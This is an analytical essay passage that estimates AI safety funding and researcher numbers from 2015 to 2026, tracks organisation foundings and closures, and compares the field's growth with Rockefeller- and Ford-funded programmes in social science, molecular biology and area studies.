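Open Philanthropy's own growth in these years is hard to see from single grants. *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* fitted a straight line to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021, in 2020 dollars, and found a rise of about $9 million a year. The line's forecasts can also be used to find the average, because such a line always passes through the mean of its data. The forecast for 2025 was $105 million. Removing the assumed inflation of 1.75 per cent a year and going back seven years along the line gives about $31 million for 2018, the middle year, which is also the seven-year average. The forecast for 2030 gives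 the same average. Open Philanthropy therefore committed about $216 million through 107 grants, or about $2 million per grant.

Spending varied widely from year to year, and the trend line explains only 42 per cent of that variation, so the average is more useful. Open Philanthropy had clearly become the dominant funder by 2018, the year on which both averages centre, because its average of $31 million is a little over three quarters of the $40 million figure from 80,000 Hours.

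Two smaller funds also made AI safety grants. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* attributes about $53 million of these grants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started in 2019 and distributes mainly Jaan Tallinn's money. About $30 million of that came in 2023, so the fund averaged about $6 million a year before then. The overview attributes about $10 million to the Long-Term Future Fund, which has made small grants since 2017, many of them to individuals. That fund gave $4.3 million in 2023 and averaged about $1 million a year before then.

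These figures allow a rough estimate of total funding in 2020. The total would have been $40 million if it had stayed at its 2017–2019 average. If Open Philanthropy was on its trend line, it gave $50 million, and the two smaller funds bring the total to $57 million. I use $50 million as the 2020 total below.

### A boom, a bankruptcy and a second boom

The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when the exchange went bankrupt. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts its AI safety grants at about $20 million from February to June and about $32 million from February to August. Many recipients had to return money they received after 11 August, which makes the difference between the two figures less important. Open Philanthropy probably committed about $75 million in 2022. This estimate subtracts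 $216 million for 2015–2021 and $46 million for 2023 from its $336 million total for AI safety, assuming that the total runs to the end of 2023. If so, the Future Fund supplied between 20% and 30% of the year's AI safety funding.

Commitments fell to about $77 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy gave $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $4.3 million. Because the Long-Term Future Fund had received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy, the total counts that amount only once.

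For 2024, the same overview lists $111.2 million in AI safety funding, based on public records. This includes $10 million from the US National Science Foundation, $9.9 million from OpenAI and $3 million from a fund that AI companies helped to set up. Without these three sources, the philanthropic total is about $88 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million.

The organisation's own figures are much higher. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In 2022, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, had expected it to give about $70 million to AI in 2025, which was far too low even allowing for a broader definition.

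Donors other than Coefficient gave about $150 million in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors, directed $60 million. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million. Longterm Wiki puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round at $34.3 million, of which 86 per cent, or $29.5 million, was for AI. Schmidt Sciences gave about $10 million. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has raised $30 million in three years, so $10 million a year is a reasonable guess. Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund gave most of the rest. With Coefficient's $351 million, the total is about $500 million.

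Funding should be much higher in 2026. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion, and it committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Longview will reach about $350 million if the second half of the year matches the first, and Macroscopic plans $100 million.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the most important newcomer. It gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. By the middle of 2026 it had announced $130 million in grants, and it plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. Its "AI resilience" work covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models, so any figure for AI safety alone is a guess. If we assume $250 million from the foundation and about $90 million from the smaller donors, that would bring philanthropic commitments in 2026 to $1.8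 billion.

| Year | Philanthropic commitments | Largest funder's share | How the figure was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $10 million | Musk, about 60% | Future of Life Institute grants, plus $2.6 million spent by older nonprofits |
| 2016 | $5 million (spent, not committed) | unclear | Farquhar's count without company researchers |
| 2017–2019 | $40 million a year | Open Philanthropy, about 75% | Three-year average plus a guess for other donors |
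| 2020 | $40–57 million | Open Philanthropy, 75–90% | Previous average or trend line |
| 2021 | $40–66 million | Open Philanthropy, 75–90% | Previous average or trend line |
| 2022 | $100–115 million | Open Philanthropy, 65–75% | Subtraction, plus FTX and smaller funds |
| 2023 | $77 million | Open Philanthropy, 60% | Three largest funds |
| 2024, narrow | $88 million | Open Philanthropy, 72% | Public grant records |
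| 2024, broad | $220 million | Open Philanthropy, about 75% | Mostly funders' own totals |
| 2025 | $500 million | Coefficient Giving, 70% | Mostly funders' own totals |
| 2026 | $1,800 million (expected) | Coefficient Giving, about 55% | Plans and half-year figures |

One organisation has supplied well over half the money in every year since 2017 for which there is an estimate. Its share would fall in 2026 only because other funders' spending is growing even faster.

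### Why the totals for one year disagree

The two rows for 2024 differ mainly because one source puts Open Philanthropy's spending at $63.6 million and the other at $168 million. Part of the gap is money from donors other than Good Ventures. According to Open Philanthropy's review of 2024, its database generally omits grants it advised for these donors, who supplied about 15 per cent of the funds it raised or directed that year. That share is too small to explain the whole difference. A larger part probably arises because the organisation ran its training courses, fellowships and career support under a separate programme for global catastrophic risks, which a search for AI grants would miss. The broader figure of $168 million is the right one to compare with Ruml's fellowships and buildings.

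Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) implies an even broader figure. It says that philanthropy for reducing climate risk, $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times philanthropy for "AI safety and security" in 2024. That would put the AI total at $450–750 million, though it doesn't list what the total includes. Open Philanthropy's $168 million was between 22 and 37 per cent of this total, rather than three quarters, so estimates of how much the field depends on one donor vary with what the field is taken to include.

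Even within technical work, it is not always clear what counts as safety research. Open Philanthropy spent roughly $25 million in 2024 on better tests of what AI agents can do. These tests help governments spot dangerous abilities, but developers can also use them to measure progress, so a strict definition might exclude them. The $25 million is equal to about 40% of the $63.6 million in the narrow count.

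Double counting, by contrast, makes the totals too high. About 40 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, so adding the two funders' grants together counts some dollars twice. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) removed from Open Philanthropy's list any grant that also appeared in the lists of the funds it supported. The 2025 and 2026 totals above still include any such duplicates. They may nevertheless be too low overall, since Coefficient's public grants from the two relevant funds in 2025 now come to about $400 million, which would raise that year's total to $550 million.

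Counting money when it is committed rather than when it is spent also inflates the figures, especially for the most recent years. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments made in 2025 to fund the organisation's expansion, which it probably had not fully spent by the end of that year. If Coefficient paid each commitment in three equal yearly instalments, starting in the year it was made, its commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026 would give grantees about $500 million in 2026, half the amount committed that year. If commitments then stopped growing, payments would keep rising for two more years.

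### Governments, companies and universities

Philanthropic totals leave out three kinds of spending, none of them well documented. One is government spending. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million, roughly $125 million, for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. This was more than all the philanthropic commitments of that year. It is hard to convert into a yearly figure. One reader of *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* allotted $20 million of it to 2024 but was unsure how many years the money was meant to last. In the United States, the National Science Foundation's AI safety programme was worth $20 million over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

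Companies rarely publish what their safety teams cost. The same overview estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, spend a combined $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. It multiplies the size of each team by an average salary, then doubles the result to cover taxes, offices and computing. The doubling is based on two nonprofits whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages. Companies probably use far more computing power per researcher than nonprofits do, so the estimate is likely to be low. The team sizes are also several years old. Even so, including this spending would have raised the philanthropic total for 2023 by about 40 per cent.

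University spending is the hardest to estimate. The overview suggests that academic work on related topics, such as making AI systems more robust or easier to interpret, might contribute as much as effective altruist donors do, even after a heavy discount for work that is only indirectly relevant. This estimate is the product of two guesses, but including it would double the total.

I leave all three out of the growth rates and the comparison below. The figures for the older fields also exclude government money, and adding it only for some years would make better record-keeping look like growth.

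### How fast spending grew

Philanthropic commitments rose from about $10 million in 2015 to about $50 million in 2020, an average increase of 38 per cent a year, or a doubling time of 2.2 years. Given the range for 2020, the annual increase could be anywhere from 32 to 42 per cent.

Estimates of annual spending on AI safety rose from about $50 million in 2020 to $500 million in 2025, growing 58 per cent a year and doubling every 1.5 years. This rate is too high, because the 2020 figure rests on public grants under a narrow label and the 2025 figure on funders' broader totals. One way to correct for this is to take the narrow figure for 2024, $88 million, and raise it by as much as the broad total rose the following year. This gives about $200 million for 2025, which lowers growth since 2020 to 32 per cent a year and lengthens the doubling time to 2.5 years. The correction probably goes too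 far, since public records have become less complete. Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than double the year before, and the old database would have left out most of that.

The true annual growth rate for 2020–2025 therefore lies between 32 and 58 per cent. Prices rose by about a quarter over those five years, so growth after inflation was about six percentage points lower. Spending did not clearly grow faster in the second half of the decade than in the first until the very end, because the narrow count for 2024 was still below the total for 2022.

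Over the whole decade, AI safety spending had a doubling time of between 1.8 and 2.3 years, compared with about three and a half years for area studies and nearly eleven for Weaver's division in the 1930s. AI safety grew faster partly because it started at only $10 million.

### Four programmes side by side

The table orders the programmes by age, counting from each field's first large grant. The rows for older programmes repeat the averages and documented years worked out earlier. For AI safety, the first row shows an average of about $35 million a year, of which Open Philanthropy gave $31 million.

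| Programme | Calendar years | Years since first large grant | Dollars per year at the time | 2025 value by prices | 2025 value by output share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social science: the Memorial | 1922–1929 | up to 6 | at least $2.9 million | $53 million | $963 million |
| AI safety: all philanthropy | 2015–2021 | 0–6 | $35 million | $45 million | $52 million |
| Area studies: Rockefeller | 1946–1954 | 0–8 | $0.9 million | $12 million | $91 million |
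| Molecular biology: whole natural sciences division | 1938 | 5 | $2.95 million | $67 million | $1,038 million |
| Molecular biology: experimental biology only | 1932–1958 | up to 25 | $1.8 million | $32 million | $245 million |
| AI safety: narrow count | 2025 | 10 | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| AI safety: broad count | 2025 | 10 | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Area studies: Ford, grants spread over five years | 1960–1961 | 14–15 | $8.6 million | $93 million | $471 million |
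| Social science: Rockefeller Foundation division | 1938 | 15 | $3–4 million (estimate) | $68–91 million | $1,060–1,410 million |

AI safety was not unusually well funded in its first seven years. Adjusted for inflation, it received slightly less per year than the Memorial gave to social science and nearly four times what Rockefeller gave to area studies. As a share of national output, it received the least of the four fields, about one eighteenth of the share the Memorial gave to social science and just over half the share Rockefeller gave to area studies.

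By 2025, AI safety's rank depends on whether spending is adjusted for prices or measured as a share of output. Adjusted for prices, AI safety spending is the largest on both the narrow and broad counts. It is at least twice that of Ford's programme on either count, and more than nine times that of the Memorial's on the broad count. As a share of output, the broad count is about half the Memorial's programme and roughly equal to Ford's, while the narrow count is below both and below the long-run average for experimental biology.

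The Memorial's programme was worth about $315 million a year by the rough rule for hiring costs, which converts $1 million in 1925 to $110 million today. AI safety spending passed that level in 2025 on the broad count but not on the narrow one. If the plans for 2026 hold, spending will reach $1.8 billion, more than every figure in the table under both conversions.

The comparison favours AI safety in that its rows add up many donors, whereas each older row covers a single foundation. Counting the older fields' other donors would probably not close the spending gap in 2025 prices. But AI safety and Ford's field are nearly tied as a share of economic output, and there the extra donors could easily put Ford's field ahead.

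### Safety money and the industry's money

No older field had to keep up with an industry growing as fast as AI. The best available measure of that growth is data-centre spending, which was a little over $20 billion in 2015 and over $200 billion in 2024, calculated from Berger and Oehlsen's figures. Philanthropists committed about $10 million to safety in 2015, or one dollar for every $2,000 or so that companies spent on data centres. In 2024 the ratio was one to about 2,300 on the narrow count of safety funding and one to about 900 on the broad count. The narrow count grew about ninefold over those nine years, so by that measure safety funding did no more than keep up with data-centre spending. On the broad count, it roughly doubled relative to data-centre spending.

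AI Impacts estimated from provisional data that investors put about $5 billion into AI start-ups in 2016, about 760 times what the safety field spent that year, and that this investment was growing by around 50 per cent a year. The $5 billion excludes research inside large companies such as Google. By January 2025 Anthropic alone had raised over $7 billion in venture capital, more than ten times what philanthropists had committed to AI safety in the preceding decade, whichever of the two estimates for 2024 is used.

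The commitments planned for 2026 are large enough to raise the ratio of safety giving to data-centre spending. Berger and Oehlsen cite a forecast that data-centre spending will reach $1 trillion by 2027. Safety giving would then need to be about $1.1 billion a year to match the 2024 ratio on the broad count. The $1.8 billion expected for 2026 would amount to one dollar for about every $560 spent on data centres.

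## How many researchers each field had and how fast their number grew

Funding can grow long before the number of people in a field does, so the rise in AI safety funding doesn't show how many more people now work on it. The most widely used headcount suggests that the field grew from about 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, though part of that increase comes from a more thorough search. The older fields have no known similar headcount. Records of fellowships and research grants give some idea of their growth, but they cover only the people whom one foundation paid.

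### McAleese's count of AI safety

The figure of 1,100 comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), by Stephen McAleese. He found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's full-time equivalents (FTEs) from its staff page, LinkedIn presence and published work. He calls each final number "an intuitive guess".

His technical list has 604 FTEs at organisations that are still active. The largest entries are the British government's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, with 31. More than half the groups have five people or fewer. The non-technical list adds 500 FTEs, including 50 at the European AI Office and 40 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

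McAleese had made a similar count in 2022. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* put the field at about 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers, rounded up from 277 and 86. He gave lower and upper bounds for each organisation, which add up to 140 and 761 people. The true range is narrower, because the errors wouldn't all go in the same direction, but the 2022 total is still a weak base for calculating a growth rate.

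### Why one dataset gives two growth rates

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the number of technical staff from 2010 to 2025 and found growth of 21 per cent a year, or a doubling time of 3.6 years. His totals for the whole field rose from 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, which implies growth of 40 per cent a year and a doubling time of just over two years.

Part of the gap arises because the curve covers only technical staff. Their number doubled in three years (26 per cent a year), while the number of non-technical staff grew fivefold (71 per cent a year). On Google Scholar, 45 researchers used the "AI governance" tag in 2022 and more than 300 did in 2025, which also suggests fast growth in non-technical work. McAleese puts non-technical growth at about 30 per cent a year, but this is only an average, because he fitted a straight line to those numbers. A straight line adds the same number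 of people every year, so its percentage growth falls over time.

The technical curve is also too high in its early years, because McAleese assumed that every organisation had as many staff when it opened as it has now. He lists 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, which opened in 2010, so the model includes 30 people there in 2010. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought at most 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI, compared with about 50 in the model. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and suggested that a more realistic model would start each organisation with one person and add staff steadily. His 2022 model worked in much the same way and gave growth of 28 per cent a year.

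The rate of 40 per cent, on the other hand, is probably too high because McAleese searched more widely the second time. His 2022 lists don't name 31 organisations that, judging by the founding dates in his 2025 lists, already existed then and now have about 260 FTEs. The Stanford Center for AI Safety, with 20 FTEs, is one. If all 260 people had worked there in 2022, that year's total would have been about 660, and the field would have grown by a little under 20 per cent a year since. This correction goes too far, because most of these organisations must have grown since 2022, and the 2022 total already included 90 people under "other", some of whom may have worked at them. The whole field seems most likely to have grown by 25 to 35 per cent a year.

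*AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay from November 2025, reports that "deployed research talent" grows by 25 per cent a year, which is at the bottom of that range. It also reports that applications for fellowships at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, grow by 80 per cent a year. The author founded an AI safety organisation and argues that the field should expand faster, so the low figure suits the argument.

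### What the count misses

One error that readers found had little effect on the count. The first version listed Apart Research, which organises research events and fellowships, twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. McAleese replaced the two rows with a single entry of 30, and the number of active technical staff fell from 620 to 604.

The figures for companies are less reliable. McAleese lists a total of 85 technical staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, plus 20 non-technical staff at the first two and none at Anthropic. One reader was surprised by how low the numbers were, and another thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had tried to count teams working full-time on safety, judging partly by their research agendas and publications. He said he might be underestimating companies that had grown quickly.

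A later count by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai was much higher. It found 373 safety staff at the same three companies and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to*, a Bloomberg column that Mint reprinted in March 2026. Glass.ai searched public profiles and used a generous definition that included fellows on temporary contracts and people who look for software flaws in return for rewards. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but declined to give their own. Using 373 instead of McAleese's 105 would raise the field's total to about 1,370.

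University researchers are harder to count because many of them work on safety without using the label. A reader at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, put its technical staff at about 18, compared with 10 on McAleese's list. He argued that the list counts only people at AI safety organisations, a smaller group than everyone working on AI safety. McAleese agreed that his method would miss, for example, someone who studies language models and spends only part of the year on safety.

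The same reader noted that many Chinese groups were missing. The technical list has one, at Peking University, with 10 FTEs, or less than 2 per cent of the total. *AI safety*, a data page from the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research publications, reports that authors at Chinese institutions contributed to 12 per cent of English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024. Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences ranked second and third among all institutions. The observatory defines safety much more broadly than McAleese does, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the difference in definitions probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

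Some entries are too high. The non-technical list includes 25 FTEs at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a staff member there thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of very advanced AI. The rest studied wider questions in ethics and the humanities. McAleese said he could lower the estimate.

Another reader noticed that the 2025 dataset showed more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2022 version had shown fewer than 50. The reader argued that if each new count finds people the last one missed, the present count may be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed the model for earlier years. The change to the model raised the estimates for earlier years without adding anyone to the 2025 count, which weakens the reader's argument. Still, with the company figures and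 the missing academics included, a total of 1,500 to 2,000 for 2025 is quite plausible.

Still larger totals use wider definitions. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* cites an estimate that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks, but according to the wiki's own check, not all of them work on the danger of AI systems seeking power. There seems to be no full headcount for 2026 yet. Applying growth of 25 to 35 per cent to McAleese's total would give about 1,400 to 1,500 people, without correcting for anyone he missed.

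### Publications, and AI research as a whole

Counting papers provides a check that doesn't depend on finding organisations. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted by three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, based on titles and abstracts. It found 9 safety papers in 2019, 48 in 2022 and 744 in 2025. In 2026, two of the conferences had accepted 999 safety papers before the third took place.

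The number of safety papers therefore grew more than 15-fold between 2022 and 2025, while McAleese's headcount less than tripled. Most of the difference comes from authors outside specialist safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a safety organisation or funder that the study tracked. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the researchers could retrieve had such a link, though they think they missed about a tenth of these links.

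The other 800 or so papers could have up to 3,200 authors, since *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that AI papers in recent years have had about four authors each. Many authors will have written more than one paper, though, and most probably spend only part of their time on safety. The figure can't be converted into FTEs, but it suggests that McAleese's organisations employ a minority of the people who publish on the subject.

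Counts of conference papers omit almost all policy research, as well as the blog posts, reports and rejected work that make up much of AI safety's output. Some of the increase in these counts may come from researchers who now describe their existing work on robustness or interpretability as safety research because the topic has become popular.

The observatory's series is steadier because it counts far more articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that about 30,000 safety articles appeared between 2017 and 2022, and that the annual number rose by 315 per cent, or 33 per cent a year. The updated version, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found almost the same rate for 2018 to 2023. ETO's definition covers subjects such as algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which McAleese left out in 2022. Two literature reviews date the start of the rise to around the time large-scale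 philanthropy arrived. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) puts it in 2015, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) puts it in 2016.

AI research as a whole was also growing fast, as the table shows.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety staff: McAleese's totals | 2022–2025 | 40% | 2.1 years |
| AI safety staff: 2022 total raised for missed organisations | 2022–2025 | 19% | 4.1 years |
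| AI safety articles: ETO's broad definition | 2017–2022 | 33% | 2.4 years |
| All AI articles: ETO | 2017–2022 | at least 15% | at most 5 years |
| AI safety papers at three conferences | 2022–2025 | 149% | 9 months |
| All papers at the same conferences | 2022–2025 | 35% | 2.3 years |

ETO's figure for all AI research comes from *The state of global AI research*, which says only that output "more than doubled" in those five years. Safety publications grew faster than AI publications on both measures, and their share of the conferences' papers rose from 1 per cent in 2022 to 6 per cent in 2025.

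The number of people in dedicated safety jobs did not clearly grow faster than AI research. One of McAleese's readers estimated that research on making AI more capable grows by 30 to 40 per cent a year, and noted that OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. The dataset behind *Predicting Star Scientists* shows a similar rate over a longer period, with the number of AI authors rising from 194 in 2000 to nearly 54,000 in 2019, or 34 per cent a year. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that the number of AI authors peaked in 2023, which could reflect a real slowdown or a gap in the latest data.

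AI safety's growth rate of 25 to 35 per cent is ordinary for fields connected to AI in this period, though it would be remarkable in most academic subjects. Safety remains a small part of the work at the four companies, where the 373 people Glass.ai identified were about 3 per cent of the more than 11,000 employees.

### Fellows and grantees in the older fields

The firmest number for social science is the Rockefeller Archive Center's count of 165 foreign fellows whom the Memorial funded from 1924 to 1928, about 33 a year, across every social science discipline. This isn't a count of social scientists working in America, since many of these fellows presumably went home. It also leaves out the Memorial's American fellows and those whom the Social Science Research Council selected. The larger effect may have been on people who never held a fellowship, such as the full-time teachers whom the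 London School of Economics hired with the Memorial's money.

The natural sciences have a longer record. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Rockefeller Foundation Contributions to Physics Research*, the Rockefeller Foundation began paying for fellowships through the National Research Council in 1919. The council awarded 13 in the first year, six in physics and seven in chemistry, and the total passed 1,000 within about 30 years. That averages about 34 new fellows a year, roughly as many as the Memorial took from abroad.

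Around 1930, the number of new fellows each year was probably well above the average of 34. The foundation spent an average of $465,000 a year on these fellowships from 1929 to 1932, so with only 34 new fellows a year, each would have cost nearly $14,000, twice what Weaver's typical project received annually. A higher intake around 1930 would mean that the number rose quickly during the 1920s and fell later. The fellowships covered all the natural sciences and started 14 years before Weaver's programme, so they are a better guide to how many trained scientists he could draw on than to how many joined his new field.

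Weaver's grants are closer to a count of the field. The number of biology projects grew from five in 1933 to 39 by the end of 1934, but later numbers have to be estimated from budgets. The foundation's budget for experimental biology was $1.8 million to $2.7 million a year. If 62.5 per cent of that went directly to research, as in Weaver's programme as a whole, and each project cost the typical $6,700 a year, the foundation could have supported 170 to 250 projects at once. The real number was probably lower because some later grants were much larger. A project could employ several people, but most of its senior scientists already had university posts, so the grants often changed what scientists worked on without adding to their number.

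Area studies has the weakest evidence on researcher numbers, although it trained newcomers on a large scale. Ford spent an average of $1.4 million a year on fellowships. If a year's study and travel cost $5,000 to $10,000, which is only an assumption, that would have supported 140 to 280 people at a time. Recipient lists would show how many fellows there were, but they wouldn't include people who trained with university or federal money.

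The number of doctorates in foreign languages and area subjects would be a better measure of new specialists, since it includes students whom Ford never paid. It would lag behind the spending by several years and miss economists and political scientists who specialised in a region but took degrees in their own discipline. Membership counts for the associations for Asian, Slavic or Middle Eastern studies would include some of these people. But associations also admit students, retired scholars and interested outsiders, and a new association can grow quickly by signing up people already in the field.

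Fellowships in AI safety are now far more numerous. In spring 2026, training programmes for researchers were estimated to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year. Even the lower number is nearly twice McAleese's figure for the whole field in 2025. Many of these programmes are short, but if they last three months on average, they provide 500 to 625 person-years of training, about double the most that Ford's fellowships probably supported in a typical year. Some graduates take more than one fellowship and others leave the field, so most shouldn't be counted as new researchers.

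### Growth over the first ten years

In its first decade, AI safety probably grew by between 27 and 43 per cent a year, doubling every two to three years. Going from at most 30 people in 2015 to 1,100 in 2025 means growth of at least 43 per cent a year, but the reader who remembered 30 was using a narrower definition than McAleese. McAleese's method would put about 105 people in the field in 2015, including both technical and non-technical, which lowers the rate to 27 per cent.

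Only Weaver's programme allows even a rough comparison. If the number of projects rose from 39 at the end of 1934 to between 170 and 250 in 1943, it grew by 18 to 23 per cent a year and doubled every 3.3 to 4.2 years. This calculation leaves out the programme's first year, when the number rose from five to 39, because that rise mainly reflects the start of grantmaking. It also assumes that the later budgets went entirely to typical grants, so the rate is more likely to be too high than too low.

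AI safety therefore seems to have grown faster than molecular biology did at the same age, with annual growth perhaps one and a half times as high. The difference in funding growth is much larger, because Weaver could add projects on an almost flat budget by moving money out of buildings and endowments.

We can't calculate from these proxies how fast the number of researchers grew in social science or area studies. Area studies may have come closer to AI safety's growth rate than social science did, particularly after 1958, when the federal government joined the Ford Foundation in supporting students.

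### Spending per researcher

Philanthropists didn't pay for everyone on McAleese's lists, so dividing the money by the number of people means first leaving out the staff of governments and the large AI companies. That leaves about 325 people in 2022 and 860 in 2025.

| Year and measure of funding | Philanthropic money | People | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, commitments | $100–115 million | 325 | $310,000–350,000 |
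| 2025, narrow count of commitments | $200 million | 860 | $230,000 |
| 2025, broad count, estimated payments | $340 million | 860 | $400,000 |
| 2025, broad count of commitments | $500 million | 860 | $580,000 |

The estimated payments again spread Coefficient Giving's commitments over three years and assume other donors pay immediately. These figures aren't salaries, because the money also pays for computing, offices, conferences and stipends for fellows whom McAleese doesn't count. If he missed half the people philanthropy supports, the true figures would be half as large.

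It isn't clear whether spending per person rose between 2022 and 2025. The narrow count, which matches the 2022 estimate more closely, suggests that it fell by about a third, while the broad count suggests that it rose. A clearer increase is likely in 2026, because commitments of $1.8 billion would be more than three times the 2025 total and the number of researchers is very unlikely to have tripled in a year.

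Among the older programmes, only Weaver's allows a similar comparison. Adjusted for prices, his typical project grant was worth $157,000 a year, less than AI safety spends per person on any of these measures, and it might have had to support several people. The rough rule for hiring costs gives a much higher figure of roughly $1 million, which is the grant's value scaled by share of economic output ($2.8 million) divided by population growth of about 2.7-fold since 1935. Weaver's money also went further because universities already paid most of the senior scientists and covered the overheads, while many AI safety groups have to pay for both out of their grants.

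## How many institutions were founded and how many lasted

Founders started about three AI safety organisations a year in 2016–2020 and about 15 a year in 2021–2024. The older foundation programmes created institutions more slowly. But a typical AI safety organisation founded in 2024 has only three or four staff, and more than half of the field's organisations are too new for anyone to know whether they will last.

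### AI safety foundings by year

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a founding year for every organisation on its two lists. The original technical list had 70 entries, but Apart Research appeared twice. Of the 69 different organisations, 64 were founded in 2016 or later, including 48 in 2021–2024. The non-technical list has 45 organisations, 39 of them founded in 2016 or later, including 24 in 2021–2024. This list is probably missing four organisations, because the post's text gives a total of 49. Six organisations, including OpenAI and the British AI Security Institute, appear on both lists, so there are 108 different organisations in all.

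Twenty of the 108 aren't really new institutions, so the table's final column leaves them out. Thirteen are individual professors' research groups at existing universities, and two are people who work alone. Four are AI companies. McAleese dates Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic from roughly the year the company began, not the year it set up a safety team, but dates Meta from 2025, when it set up its team. The last is Open Philanthropy, a funder, which McAleese lists under 2017 although it began making AI safety grants in 2015.

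| Year founded | Technical list | Non-technical list | Different organisations | New institutions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2015 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 2016 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 2017 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2018 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 2019 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2020 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 7 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 | 16 | 11 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 | 16 | 16 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 | 25 | 24 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
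| Total | 69 | 45 | 108 | 88 |

A few dates in the last column are still doubtful. Truthful AI, a nonprofit led by Owain Evans, appears under 2016, but the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, lists work by Evans from 2017 and 2021 among its own papers, so 2016 seems to mark the start of his research rather than the organisation's founding. METR appears under 2023, when it became independent, but it started a year earlier as a team at another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Moving these two would not change the trend. Missing organisations matter more, and one of McAleese's readers thought there were dozens.

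The fall in 2025 probably reflects incomplete data rather than a slowdown. McAleese collected the data in September, as he pointed out when a reader suggested that the curve was starting to flatten. New groups are also hard to find by searching the web, because many have barely published anything.

The number of institutions founded each year rose much faster than the percentage growth rate of the total. An average of 3.2 institutions opened each year from 2016 to 2020, and 14.5 from 2021 to 2024. Over the same two periods, growth in the total rose from 25 per cent a year to 36 per cent, and the doubling time fell from 3.2 years to 2.3. Most of the rise in foundings occurred because steady percentage growth adds more institutions each year as a field gets larger. McAleese's own curves, which include the professors and companies, show growth of 24 per cent a year for technical organisations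 and about 30 per cent for non-technical ones.

### Closures missing from the lists

The technical list shows three closures, all in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a professor's group at New York University. Only the Future of Humanity Institute was an institution that ceased to exist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute switched from technical research to policy and public outreach, so McAleese records it as closing in 2024 on the technical list and opening that year on the non-technical list. The non-technical list has no column for closures.

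At least three groups that closed are missing from both lists. One, the Center for AI Policy, lobbied the US Congress for strict safety laws and held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years before its money ran out. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, by a former employee, blames both the group's hasty hiring and funders for holding advocacy to too high a standard. It estimates that advocacy gets less than 3 per cent of AI safety funding. A former employee has reason to stress the funders' part, but the essay says that conversations during the writing led its author to place more of the blame on the group.

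Arkose, a nonprofit, tried to interest experienced machine learning researchers in safety through individual calls. It spoke to 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025, and 78 per cent of those who gave feedback said the call had sped up their involvement. According to *Arkose is closing*, it applied to every major funder of this kind of work, was rejected with little or no explanation, and decided to close. The third group, AI Safety Support, helped newcomers enter the field. A commenter on *Shutting Down AI Safety Support* attributed its closure entirely to lack of funding and warned that such groups are hard to restart because people who aren't paid move on.

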